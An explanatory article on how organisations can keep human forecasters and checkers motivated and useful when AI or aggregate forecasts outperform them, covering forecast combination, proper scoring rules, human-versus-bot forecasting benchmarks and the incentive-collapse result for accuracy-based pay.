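# Keeping people motivated and informative when machine aggregates outperform them

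## The problem: the group needs people whom it outperforms

Organisations increasingly ask people for judgments on questions that a machine answers more accurately than they do. For example, a hospital clinician may check wrist X-rays for fractures after seeing the software's answer for each one. Suppose the software is wrong on 5 films in 100, so its error rate, p, is 0.05, while the clinician working alone is wrong on 12. If the hospital pays for correct answers, the clinician earns more by always agreeing with the software than by relying on their own reading, and does far less work. But the hospital wants a clinician there because the software is sometimes wrong, and a clinician who always agrees with it catches none of its errors.

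The same difficulty arises wherever people contribute to an aggregate, meaning a single answer combined from many sources. Examples include an ensemble of models, the average of a crowd's guesses, and the price in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at $0.30, the market implies a probability of about 30%. The contributors, meaning people whose judgments feed an aggregate or check an AI's output, may be employees, volunteers or players on a forecasting site. Forecasters have recently begun to face this problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports no significant gap between professionals and a team of the best bots, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI probably matches the strongest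 human forecasters. The organizers have to reward people for what the aggregate still needs from them, even though it outscores each of them.

### Why an average usually beats its members

Suppose three people estimate how many patients will come to an emergency department tomorrow. They guess 90, 104 and 112, and 100 patients come. The first guess is 10 too low and the others are 4 and 12 too high. Most of the error cancels in the average, 102, which is closer than any of the three guesses. Averaging works best when the guesses fall on both sides of the truth. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecast combinations* that forecasts rarely do, because forecasters tend to draw on overlapping information and use similar methods.

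The example illustrates an exact identity, the diversity prediction theorem. The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of their guesses around their own mean. In the example, 86.7 minus 82.7 is 4, the square of the average's error of 2. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, stress that this is a weak guarantee. The average can never do worse than its members do on average, but it can do worse than most of them. If the three people had guessed 101, 102 and 127, the average would have been 110, and two of the three would have been closer to the true value than it was. The identity also doesn't mean that a wider spread of guesses lowers the error, because wilder guesses raise both the members' average squared error and the variance.

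Besides cancelling noise, an aggregate can combine the different signals that people have about the same event, as *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) points out. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither finds it. Each then gives the third bed a probability of just under 50%, and so does the average of their forecasts, although anyone who knew what both had seen would be nearly certain the monster was there. A plain average can therefore waste information that people supply. Logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the forecasts for each bed and rescales the results to add up to 1, gives the third bed 94.6%.

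### Less accurate than the aggregate, and still useful

If the clinician's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the clinician working alone would correctly read 4.4 of the 5 films in 100 that the software gets wrong. Both would be wrong on only 0.6. They would disagree on 15.8 films in 100, and the software would be right on 11.4 of those, so the hospital cannot simply side with the clinician, but it can send all 15.8 to a senior radiologist. If the radiologist always settles them correctly, the error rate falls from 5 in 100 to 0.6. This works because the clinician, though wrong more than twice as often as the software, is wrong on mostly different films. If the clinician had copied the software's answers, there would have been no disagreements to send on, and if the clinician had missed the same faint fractures as the software, those films would not have gone to the radiologist.

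What matters, then, is r, the correlation between human and machine errors, as well as the size of the errors. For numerical forecasts the dependence has a formula, which goes back to work by Bates and Granger in 1969 that Wang and colleagues review. Let the machine's forecasts and the person's both be right on average, with errors of typical size (standard deviation) m and h. The combination with the smallest expected squared error gives the person's forecast the weight

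w = (m² − r·m·h) / (m² + h² − 2r·m·h)

and gives the machine's the rest. Say m is 4 and h is 8, so that the person is typically twice as far off. With independent errors (r = 0) the person gets a weight of 0.2, and the expected squared error falls from the machine's 16 to 12.8. The weight matters: a plain fifty-fifty average of the two would raise the error to 20, and an organisation that tried it might wrongly conclude that its people had nothing to offer. The person's best weight reaches zero when r equals m/h, here 0.5. At that point the person adds nothing to a weighted average, although neither their accuracy nor the machine's has changed.

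The same arithmetic can favour a weaker contributor over a stronger one. Adding a second model that is as accurate as the first, but whose errors correlate with the first model's at 0.9, would reduce the squared error only to 15.2, while adding the less accurate but independent person would reduce it to 12.8. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, find that in crowds generally the best person to add is often the one who differs most from the existing members, and that a group improves most on its members when their errors run in opposite directions. An organisation has to estimate m, h and r from its own records, and with few records the estimates will be rough.

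### Scoring a probability

Many contributors report probabilities, and a payment rule meant to reward accuracy can lead them to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster is paid the probability they gave to whatever happened. If they believe rain is 70% likely and say so, they expect to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If they claim to be certain of rain, they expect to earn 0.7.

Under a proper scoring rule, by contrast, a person expects the best score by reporting what they believe. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, trace such rules to meteorologists in the 1950s. The most familiar is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, let f be the reported probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then

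(f − x)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Some authors subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better, and others add up the squared errors over both outcomes, which doubles it. To see why the rule is proper, take someone who believes that the probability is q. Their expected score from reporting f works out as (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is smallest, at zero, when f equals q.

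The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. It is never above zero, and higher is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
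| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

The last two rows show how the rules differ. When the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is almost the same for a forecast of 0.99 as for one of 0.999, but the logarithmic score is 2.3 lower for 0.999, and it would be minus infinity for a forecast of 1. Neyman recommends the logarithmic score when the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters, as it does for rare disasters.

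Both rules stop encouraging honest reports if the organiser pays by rank instead of by score. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters who compete for a single prize and put the probability of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the forecaster at 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports above 0.9, she wins if it happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

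Proper scoring rules have another limit, which matters more for people working beside an AI. They reward honest reporting of any belief, including one copied from the AI. Suppose the AI shows 0.80, and a forecaster spends a day on the question and arrives at a well-founded 0.90. By the formula above, reporting 0.90 instead of 0.80 improves the expected Brier score by (0.90 − 0.80)², or 0.01. Unless the organiser pays a lot for a hundredth of a point, the forecaster earns too little to justify the day's work.

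### Three jobs for a person beside a better machine

How to reward people depends on what they are there to do. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that automation left the operators of industrial plants to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it failed. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles for people in automated decisions, including both of these and another that matters here, supplying facts that the machine lacks.

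Their example of missing facts is a program that calculates the risk of a medical treatment assuming that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient refuses transfusions on religious grounds has information that changes the answer. Contributors of such information should be rewarded for their marginal contribution, which is how much better the aggregate scores with their input than without it. Their own accuracy is a poor substitute for this measure. A forecaster who repeats the aggregate's number every week will have an excellent score and contribute nothing, while one who departs from it only on subjects they know may score worse but improve the aggregate considerably.

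Checking is different, because a person may find a mistake by looking carefully at the film or document, even if they know nothing beyond what it contains. The organisation should pay checkers for the machine errors they catch. It should also charge them something for false alarms, since the clinician above would, unaided, dispute 11.4 correct readings in every 100. Bainbridge thought the job close to impossible in some settings, because the organisation installs the automatic system for doing the work better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is working well.

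Someone kept ready for a breakdown produces nothing that can be scored on an ordinary day. They are valuable because they could take over if the software failed or met a kind of case it wasn't built for. The organisation therefore has to pay for ability it hopes not to use, which means paying for people to practise and be tested without the machine. Bainbridge observed that operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than normal running requires.

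One person often does all three jobs, and paying for one can leave the others unrewarded. A bonus for catching errors gives the clinician no reason to stay skilled at reading films without the software. Crootof and colleagues also describe roles that have little to do with accuracy, such as explaining a decision to the people it affects or bearing responsibility for it. An organisation that keeps people for those purposes should judge them by standards other than those discussed here.

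### Four ways a scheme can fail

People may stop trying. The clinician who accepts every answer on the screen is right on 95 films in 100 and so earns 95% of what a perfect checker would. Raising the rate of pay is a weak remedy. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that pay based only on accuracy must grow without limit to sustain effort as p falls to zero, a result known as incentive collapse.

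They may also copy the machine's answer, even when they work hard. A clinician who sees "no fracture" before looking at the film may study it with care and still end up agreeing with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice and to miss problems it does not flag. When this happens, r rises and the clinician's reading loses its value as separate evidence, even though the hours worked stay the same.

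Contributors may leave. A volunteer forecaster who sees the aggregate ranked above them in a weekly table has little sign that their forecasts made any difference, even in weeks when they did. Those who stay may lose their skill. Bainbridge argued that manual and mental skills fade without use. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience.

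The figures a manager watches may not show any of this. A clinician who stops reading films and copies the software goes from 88 correct answers in 100 to 95, which looks like progress. The loss appears only on the films the software gets wrong, and the hospital may not learn which those were until much later.

A designer's decisions have a natural order. The designer must first find out whether people still add information, because if they do not, the only reasons left to pay them for accuracy are to have them check the machine's answers and stand by in case it fails. Next, the designer decides how to pay for effort, which tasks to automate, and how strong an AI to give people, since a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to find and less reason to look for them. The designer must then decide when contributors see the machine's answer. This comes before measuring and paying for individual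 contributions, because once people have seen the answer, it is hard to tell what they would have said without it. Keeping contributors and maintaining their skills takes months or years, but both need a budget from the start. If a hospital does not test its clinicians' unaided reading until the software fails, it will be too late to train them.

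## Testing whether people still add information

Before paying people to work alongside a machine that outperforms them, an organisation should check that their input makes its final answers more accurate. If it doesn't, no scheme for rewarding accuracy is worth running. Comparing people's accuracy with the machine's isn't enough, because a ranking doesn't measure how often both are wrong on the same cases.

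### Deriving the best weight

Suppose again that a machine and a person forecast the same number, that both are right on average, and that their errors have typical sizes m and h and correlation r. Give the person's forecast the weight w and the machine's 1 − w. The expected squared error of the combination is

(1 − w)²m² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·m·h

With w at zero this is just m², the machine's own squared error. Moving a very small weight to the person changes it by about 2w(r·m·h − m²), which is an improvement only if r·h is smaller than m. This is why the person deserves a positive weight only when r is below m/h. As w grows, the squared terms catch up and extra weight starts to do harm. The best weight is the point where the slope of the expression is zero, and solving for it gives Bates and Granger's formula from the previous section. Putting that weight back into the expression gives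 the lowest squared error the pair can reach, m²h²(1 − r²) / (m² + h² − 2r·m·h). For a machine with error size 1 and a person with error size 1.5, the results are:

| Correlation r | Best weight on the person | Squared error (machine alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.95 |

As the correlation r rises, the benefit of including the person shrinks faster than their weight. At a correlation of 0.5 the person still gets a weight of 0.14, but the squared error falls by only 4%, which may not cover the cost of their time. Above 0.67 the best weight is negative, because the person tends to repeat and exaggerate the machine's errors, so moving away from their forecast corrects some of the error. An organisation would need a very good estimate of r to exploit that, so it is safer to set the weight to zero.

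### Running the test on past cases

An organisation can estimate w from past cases without estimating m, h and r separately. For each case, it records the machine's miss (the truth minus the machine's forecast) and the person's disagreement (their forecast minus the machine's). If both forecasts are right on average, the slope of the line that best predicts the miss from the disagreement estimates w. A slope of 0.31 means that the truth lies, on average, 31% of the way from the machine's forecast to the person's. If the slope is near zero, the person's disagreements don't help predict the machine's misses.

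A more flexible version regresses the outcome on both forecasts, with a separate coefficient for each, to allow for a person whose forecasts are habitually too high or too extreme. For yes-or-no events, the equivalent is a logistic regression on the log odds of each forecast, ln(f/(1 − f)). The coefficient on the person's forecast can be very noisy when the two forecasts are nearly the same, because the regression cannot separate their contributions. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, ran regressions of this kind on AI forecasts and market prices. Rankings of the AI forecasters by their coefficients barely agreed between random halves of the questions, with a reliability of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

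Comparing scores avoids that problem. The organisation uses its earlier cases to find the best combination of machine and person and the best use of the machine alone, then scores both on later cases. It has to hold the later cases back because adding any extra forecast, even a random one, improves the fit to the earlier cases.

Even a sample of 100 cases leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the estimated r is 0.5, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.65. For the error sizes in the table above, the person's best weight could be anywhere from 0.22 down to 0.02. Testing the whole group's pooled forecast gives a more stable result than testing people one at a time. If the pooled forecast adds information, leave-one-out scores or Shapley values can then be used to divide the credit among the group's members.

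People need to give their forecasts before they see the machine's, and both forecasts need to be made at the same time. If the person's is made later, newer information can look like insight. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark ForecastBench, Dominus (2026) compared market prices taken ten days apart on 3,175 questions. The newer prices were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older ones. Someone who only repeated the newer price would therefore seem to add information to the older one.

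### What a judgment is worth to a decision

Squared error counts every improvement in accuracy, including those that would never change what anyone does. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, instead value a judgment by what it could add to the payoff from decisions. They begin with the payoff for each combination of decision and outcome. They then work out the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only the AI's answers and knows how outcomes have varied with them. Finally, they show the same decision-maker the people's answers too:

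value of people = best average payoff with AI and people − best average payoff with AI alone

Their example is the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Being caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100, and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50, so carrying one is better when the chance of rain is above a third. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days on which the AI makes a particular forecast. With only that forecast, the decision-maker leaves the umbrella at home and loses 20 a day on average. Now suppose a person gives a warning on one in five of those days, and it rains on 60% of the days with a warning and 10% of the others. The decision-maker carries the umbrella only after a warning, and loses an average of 20 on those days and 10 on the rest. The overall average loss is 12 a day, so the warnings save 8 a day. If it rained on only 30% of the days with a warning, the decision-maker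 would never carry the umbrella. The warnings would then have no value for this decision, though they could still improve the AI's Brier score.

To estimate the value from records, Guo and colleagues train one model to predict outcomes from the AI's answers and another to do so from the AI's and the people's answers together. They choose the best decision under each model's predictions and average the difference in payoff. Both models must be evaluated on cases left out of their training, and their probabilities must be well calibrated, since the method treats those probabilities as correct. An organisation that can't put numbers on its payoffs can use the Brier score, or check whether its conclusion holds under every proper scoring rule.

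Guo and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays. They trained five image models on 12,228 of them to predict the results of two blood tests, and compared the predictions with radiologists' written reports. The reports added information to every model's predictions, and vice versa. These were standard image models rather than the strongest AI of late 2026, and a radiologist may know things about a patient that the X-ray doesn't show. A hospital with a stronger model would have to repeat the comparison, since the model's accuracy alone wouldn't show that the reports had become redundant.

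This method measures the value an ideal user could extract, and real people may get much less. In data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were genuine or AI-made fakes, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value. People's unaided judgments contained about 15%, and their AI-assisted judgments about 30%. People who saw the AI's predictions therefore failed to use much of the information in them. An organisation that tested only assisted judgments would learn that people used the AI badly, but not whether their own observations could improve its answers.

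### Professional forecasters and bots in late 2026

Forecasting tournaments offer some of the best public evidence on how people compare with AI. In FutureEval, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the organisers pick the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, then combine each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave the actual outcome. A one-point lead therefore means that the leading team gave the actual outcome a probability about 1% higher than the other team's.

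| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | 20.03 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 0.935 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the teams were equally good. The first four results come from *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of its own and others' tests, and the spring p-value is twice the one-sided value of 0.247 that Metaculus gives. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the bot team didn't help, and a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.

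Some forecasters have changed their minds as the gap between people and machines has closed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he wrote a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close, and AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament for people and bots. He works with a company that builds AI forecasting agents.

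If an organisation can combine the two teams' forecasts, a tie is a reason to keep both teams. Because the logarithm curves downward, the log score of the average of two probabilities is never worse than the average of their log scores, and it is better whenever the probabilities differ. So if two teams tie overall but disagree on individual questions, their plain average beats them both. The teams clearly did disagree in spring 2026, when the professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions and many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A rough calculation from the spread of the spring scores suggests that including the professionals would have helped, but not much. A plain average would have beaten the bots alone by at most about one point a question, and more than half of that would have come from the professionals' lead, which may have been luck.

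The advantage may also depend on the type of question. In spring the bots were ahead by 3.47 points on numerical questions but behind by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple choice. With only 9 multiple-choice questions and 27 numerical ones, the evidence is too thin to justify dividing up work by question type. An organisation could look for the same pattern in its own records.

A forecaster can be less accurate than an aggregate and still improve it. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) showed this in *AIA Forecaster*, though for an AI system rather than a person. They tested the system on 1,610 questions that they built from 322 prediction markets. Its Brier score was 0.1258, clearly worse than the market price's 0.1106, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone.

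Research by Vaticinus compares people and AI models on this kind of contribution. The people include superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Adding a superforecaster's forecasts to the market price improved the log score by about 0.09, equivalent to putting about 9% more probability on the actual outcome. For AI models run with standard prompts, the gain was about 0.001, and it didn't rise between 2024 and 2026. The human figure comes from one round in July 2024, with 23 superforecasters and 56 market questions. More elaborate AI systems seemed to add somewhat more than the standard models, although Vaticinus calls that result fragile. People running a platform that already uses one of the strongest AI systems would also need to know how much human forecasters add to that system, which may be less than they add to a market price.

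### The dispute over ForecastBench

ForecastBench covers far more questions than FutureEval, but researchers disagree about what its scores measure. Half of its questions are about published data series, such as share prices and interest rates, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a system from Cassi AI was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The Institute considers the market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events.

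Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer different questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although experiments have found that teams do better, and they rarely updated their forecasts. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure, and that the benchmark doesn't test the skill of deciding which questions to ask. Good Judgment also thinks that many market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It suspects that some AI systems mostly copy the market prices they see.

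Some superforecasters share these doubts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which one respondent pointed out that, because new systems are tested every two weeks, a system would eventually pass the human benchmark by chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already conceded part of this, warning that its statistical link from the 2024 human scores grows less reliable with time and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. A commenter on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* instead thought it unfair to the AI to compare a single model with the median of a human crowd, since the median usually beats most of the crowd's members.

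Dominus's reanalysis tests two of the objections. The first concerns whether AI systems merely copy market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The two strongest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Dominus argues that these two can fairly be tested without the correction because the dispute had singled them out before the analysis, and on that basis both beat the price. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003, but on only 57 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for their lead nearly reaches zero. The second objection concerns whether the mix of questions put people at a disadvantage. Adjusting for how uncertain the markets were changed the superforecasters' lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

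Dominus also explains why the superforecasters' published score on the market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. They made no new forecasts in that time, but the benchmark's scale shifted as its pool of questions changed, so the fall does not reflect a decline in skill.

Good Judgment's points about teamwork and updating give good reason to think that ForecastBench understates what superforecasters can do, but they don't show how much people would add to a current AI system. Estimating that requires forecasts from both on the same questions. Alur and colleagues came close by running the AIA Forecaster on the 2024 questions, where it scored 0.1076 against the superforecasters' 0.1110. But the outcomes of many of those questions were known by then, and they estimate that about 1.65% of the system's search results contained information from after the forecasting date.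 *AI Forecasting in 2026* rejects such backtests as proof of parity for this reason. The new human round would be more useful if the Institute also published how well people and AI systems forecast together.

### When to stop asking people

An organisation should stop paying people for forecasts when the largest plausible gain from including them is worth less than they cost. The lack of a statistically significant gain is not enough reason to stop, because a small test can easily miss a useful contribution. Suppose that adding people improves the Brier score on held-out cases by 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.005, and that the organisation values a full point of Brier score at $5,000 a question. The gain is then worth about $10 a question, or $25 at the top of the interval. The organisation should stop if people cost $60 a question, but it needs a larger test if they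 cost $15. Before stopping, it should also check whether people add information that a plain average fails to capture.

This rule applies only to the kinds of case in the test. Suppose one case in 200 is of an unusual kind that the machine handles badly, and a person would prevent a $100,000 loss each time. That person is worth an average of $500 per case. But a test on 100 randomly chosen cases has a 61% chance of including no unusual cases, and a test on 400 has a 13% chance. The organisation could run a careful test, find no benefit, and dismiss people who were worth many times their pay.

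Good Judgment offers a possible example. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply a higher chance that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment's Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. This is a single episode, chosen afterwards by a company with an interest in showing that people add information. It is evidence that such cases exist, but weaker evidence that people usually handle them well.

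Some kinds of question also remain poorly tested. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI equals or beats top forecasters on ordinary questions. But he writes that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at these.

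People don't necessarily have the advantage on every unusual question, though, and adding them does little to correct a mistake that the machine also makes. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year.

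An organisation that wants to keep people for rare cases should therefore specify those cases in advance and test them separately. It can collect past examples, have people and the machine answer them without access to the outcomes, and weight the results by how often such cases occur and how serious a mistake would be. It should leave out examples whose outcomes could have been in the machine's training data, which would inflate the machine's score. If very few examples remain, the organisation will have to decide whether to keep people based on how serious a missed case would be, and should treat those it keeps as a precaution until it has enough evidence to judge their accuracy.

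## Why paying for accuracy stops buying effort

Once an organisation knows that its people can improve on the machine, it has to give them a reason to try. The model that Yin and colleagues used to prove incentive collapse shows why paying for each correct answer buys less and less effort as the machine improves.

An AI shows a person an answer that is wrong with probability p. The person chooses an effort e, from 0 (accept whatever is on the screen) to 1 (check it thoroughly). If the AI is wrong, they find and correct the mistake with probability q(e), and if it is right, they leave its answer alone. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the person misses the error, so its accuracy is

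1 − p(1 − q(e))

Effort e puts a burden c(e) on the person in time and tedium, and each extra bit of effort adds more burden than the last. The person knows p and chooses the effort that maximizes expected pay minus c(e).

In the simplest version, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. With a reward R for each correct answer, the person expects to gain R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2. A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate Rp and raises the cost at the rate e, so the best choice is e = Rp, up to the maximum of 1. To get an effort of 0.8, the organisation must set R at 0.8/p:

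| AI error rate p | Reward R | Expected pay per task | Pay per corrected error | Cost of effort per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 7.84 | 98 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 15.84 | 396 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 79.84 | 9,980 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 800 | 799.84 | 999,800 | 400 |

If one unit is $10, a thorough check takes the person $5 worth of effort, and at p = 0.01 the organisation pays almost $800 for a slightly less thorough one. When p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, pay per task rises tenfold and there are a tenth as many errors to find, so pay per corrected error rises a hundredfold.

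Some of that increase, shown in the last column, is unavoidable because a checker has to go through more correct answers to find each mistake. At p = 0.01, an organisation that loses 1,000 units from each uncorrected error would gain from checking if it only had to cover the 40 units of effort, but it would lose heavily by paying 9,980.

The rest of the money pays for answers the AI got right. At p = 0.01, someone who makes no effort is correct 99% of the time and expects to earn 79.20. An effort of 0.8 raises that to 79.84. Effort therefore adds only 0.64 to expected pay, the same amount as in every other row of the table.

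Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm may rationally delay better AI, drop human checks and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI with predictable weaknesses, which can lower pay in the model. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of all cases, but every error falls within a recognisable tenth of them. People then need to check only that tenth, where p is 0.1. They correct as many errors as before, and the average pay across all cases drops from 79.84 to 0.78.

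### The two theorems

Yin and colleagues prove that the problem doesn't depend on the particular formulas for q(e) and c(e). Their first theorem covers linear payment, in which pay rises by the same amount with each correct answer, for people who are indifferent to risk. To keep effort above any given level, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that level. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case.

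An organisation might try to do better with a nonlinear rule that pays little for ordinary accuracy and a lot for the last fraction of a percent. The second theorem covers any rule under which pay depends only on which answers are correct and never falls when one more answer is correct. To sustain effort however small p becomes, such a rule must still raise expected pay as p shrinks, but the minimum for a risk-neutral person is only C·log(1/p).

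The logarithm comes from adding up the incentives needed at each level of accuracy. For an effort of 0.8 in the simple version, expected pay must rise with accuracy at a rate of 0.8/p. A linear rule must apply the steepest required rate to all answers, while a nonlinear rule can limit steep rates to the highest levels of accuracy. Adding up the rates from p = 1 downwards gives a minimum of 0.16·ln(1/p), which is 0.74 at p = 0.01 and 1.47 at p = 0.0001, while the minimum under linear pay rises a hundredfold over the same range. People who dislike risk need more, because the logarithmic bound then applies to how much they value the pay rather than to the amount.

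Ordinary spot checks save the organisation money on checking but not on pay. Suppose it checks one answer in ten and pays only for those it finds correct. The person is then a tenth as likely to be paid for a correction, so the reward has to be ten times as large, and expected pay is again 79.84 at p = 0.01. The AI is also right in 99 of 100 spot checks, so someone who does nothing passes those. Planted cases, where the organisation knows the displayed answer is wrong, change this.

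Paying people for agreeing with each other can be worse. If two people both copy the AI, they always agree, even when it is wrong. Suppose instead that a colleague makes an effort of 0.8 and that anyone who misses an error submits the AI's answer. A person who corrects an error then agrees with the colleague 80% of the time, while a person who leaves it alone agrees 20% of the time. The difference is 60 percentage points, so at p = 0.01 the reward for agreement has to be 133 instead of 80. If the colleague catches fewer than half of the errors, a person who corrects one is more likely to lose the reward than to earn it.

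### Fines and withheld pay

Both theorems assume that pay can't be negative. Without that limit, the organisation could take back the money it spends on the AI's correct answers. Suppose it pays a fixed wage for each task and charges a fine F for each error that remains. The person's effort is then Fp, so an effort of 0.8 requires a fine of 0.8/p, the same size as the reward it replaces. But the person pays the fine only when the AI errs and they miss the error, so the average fine is 0.16 a task at any p. A wage of 0.48 covers this fine and the 0.32 cost of their effort. The organisation's expected cost is therefore 0.32 a task, however accurate the AI becomes.

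The problem is the size of the fine, which is 80 at p = 0.01, or the wages from 167 tasks, and 800 at p = 0.001. Even with an effort of 0.8, a person has a 28% chance of incurring a fine before they have earned enough to pay it. Few people would accept such terms without a much higher wage, and the organisation might be unable to collect from those who did. The organisation also has to discover the errors, and if it discovers only one in ten, the fine at p = 0.01 has to be 800.

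Withholding pay has a similar effect and takes nothing from anyone. Suppose that, at p = 0.01, the organisation pays 97.5 for a batch of 100 answers if all are correct, and nothing otherwise. The best response is again an effort of 0.8, and about 82% of batches are flawless. Expected pay is about 80 per batch, or 0.80 a task, a hundredth of the cost of rewarding each correct answer separately.

The logarithmic theorem doesn't rule this out, because its proof requires one fixed rule to sustain effort at every value of p. An organisation that redesigns its rule as the AI improves can keep expected pay per task from growing. At p = 0.001, it would need a batch of about 1,000 answers and a prize of about 977. Incentive collapse is therefore a serious problem for rewards per answer and for any fixed rule, but some forms of accuracy-based pay remain affordable.

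But large batches have serious drawbacks. Nearly one batch in five would earn nothing even though the worker made the effort the organisation asked for, and anyone who realised they had already made a mistake would have no reason to be careful with the rest. The organisation also has to establish the correct answer to every task in the batch. A forecasting platform may be able to do this once events have happened, but a labelling company needs labellers largely because it doesn't have the answers.

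### Effort, beliefs and motives

The problem would disappear if the organisation could observe effort, because it could then pay 0.32 for an effort of 0.8, whatever the value of p. In practice it usually sees only proxies, such as time spent on each case, and a clinician can leave a film on the screen without studying it.

People's effort also depends on how often they think the AI errs, and they may be wrong. Suppose p is 0.01 and the reward is 80. Someone who thinks the AI errs once in 200 cases will make an effort of 0.4 instead of 0.8, while someone who thinks it errs once in 50 will make the maximum effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) studies such mistakes in a model where workers divide limited time among projects. Workers who overrate the AI put too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI makes the joint results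 worse. Workers who underrate it put in too much effort and finish fewer projects, so the gains from better AI are smaller but don't reverse.

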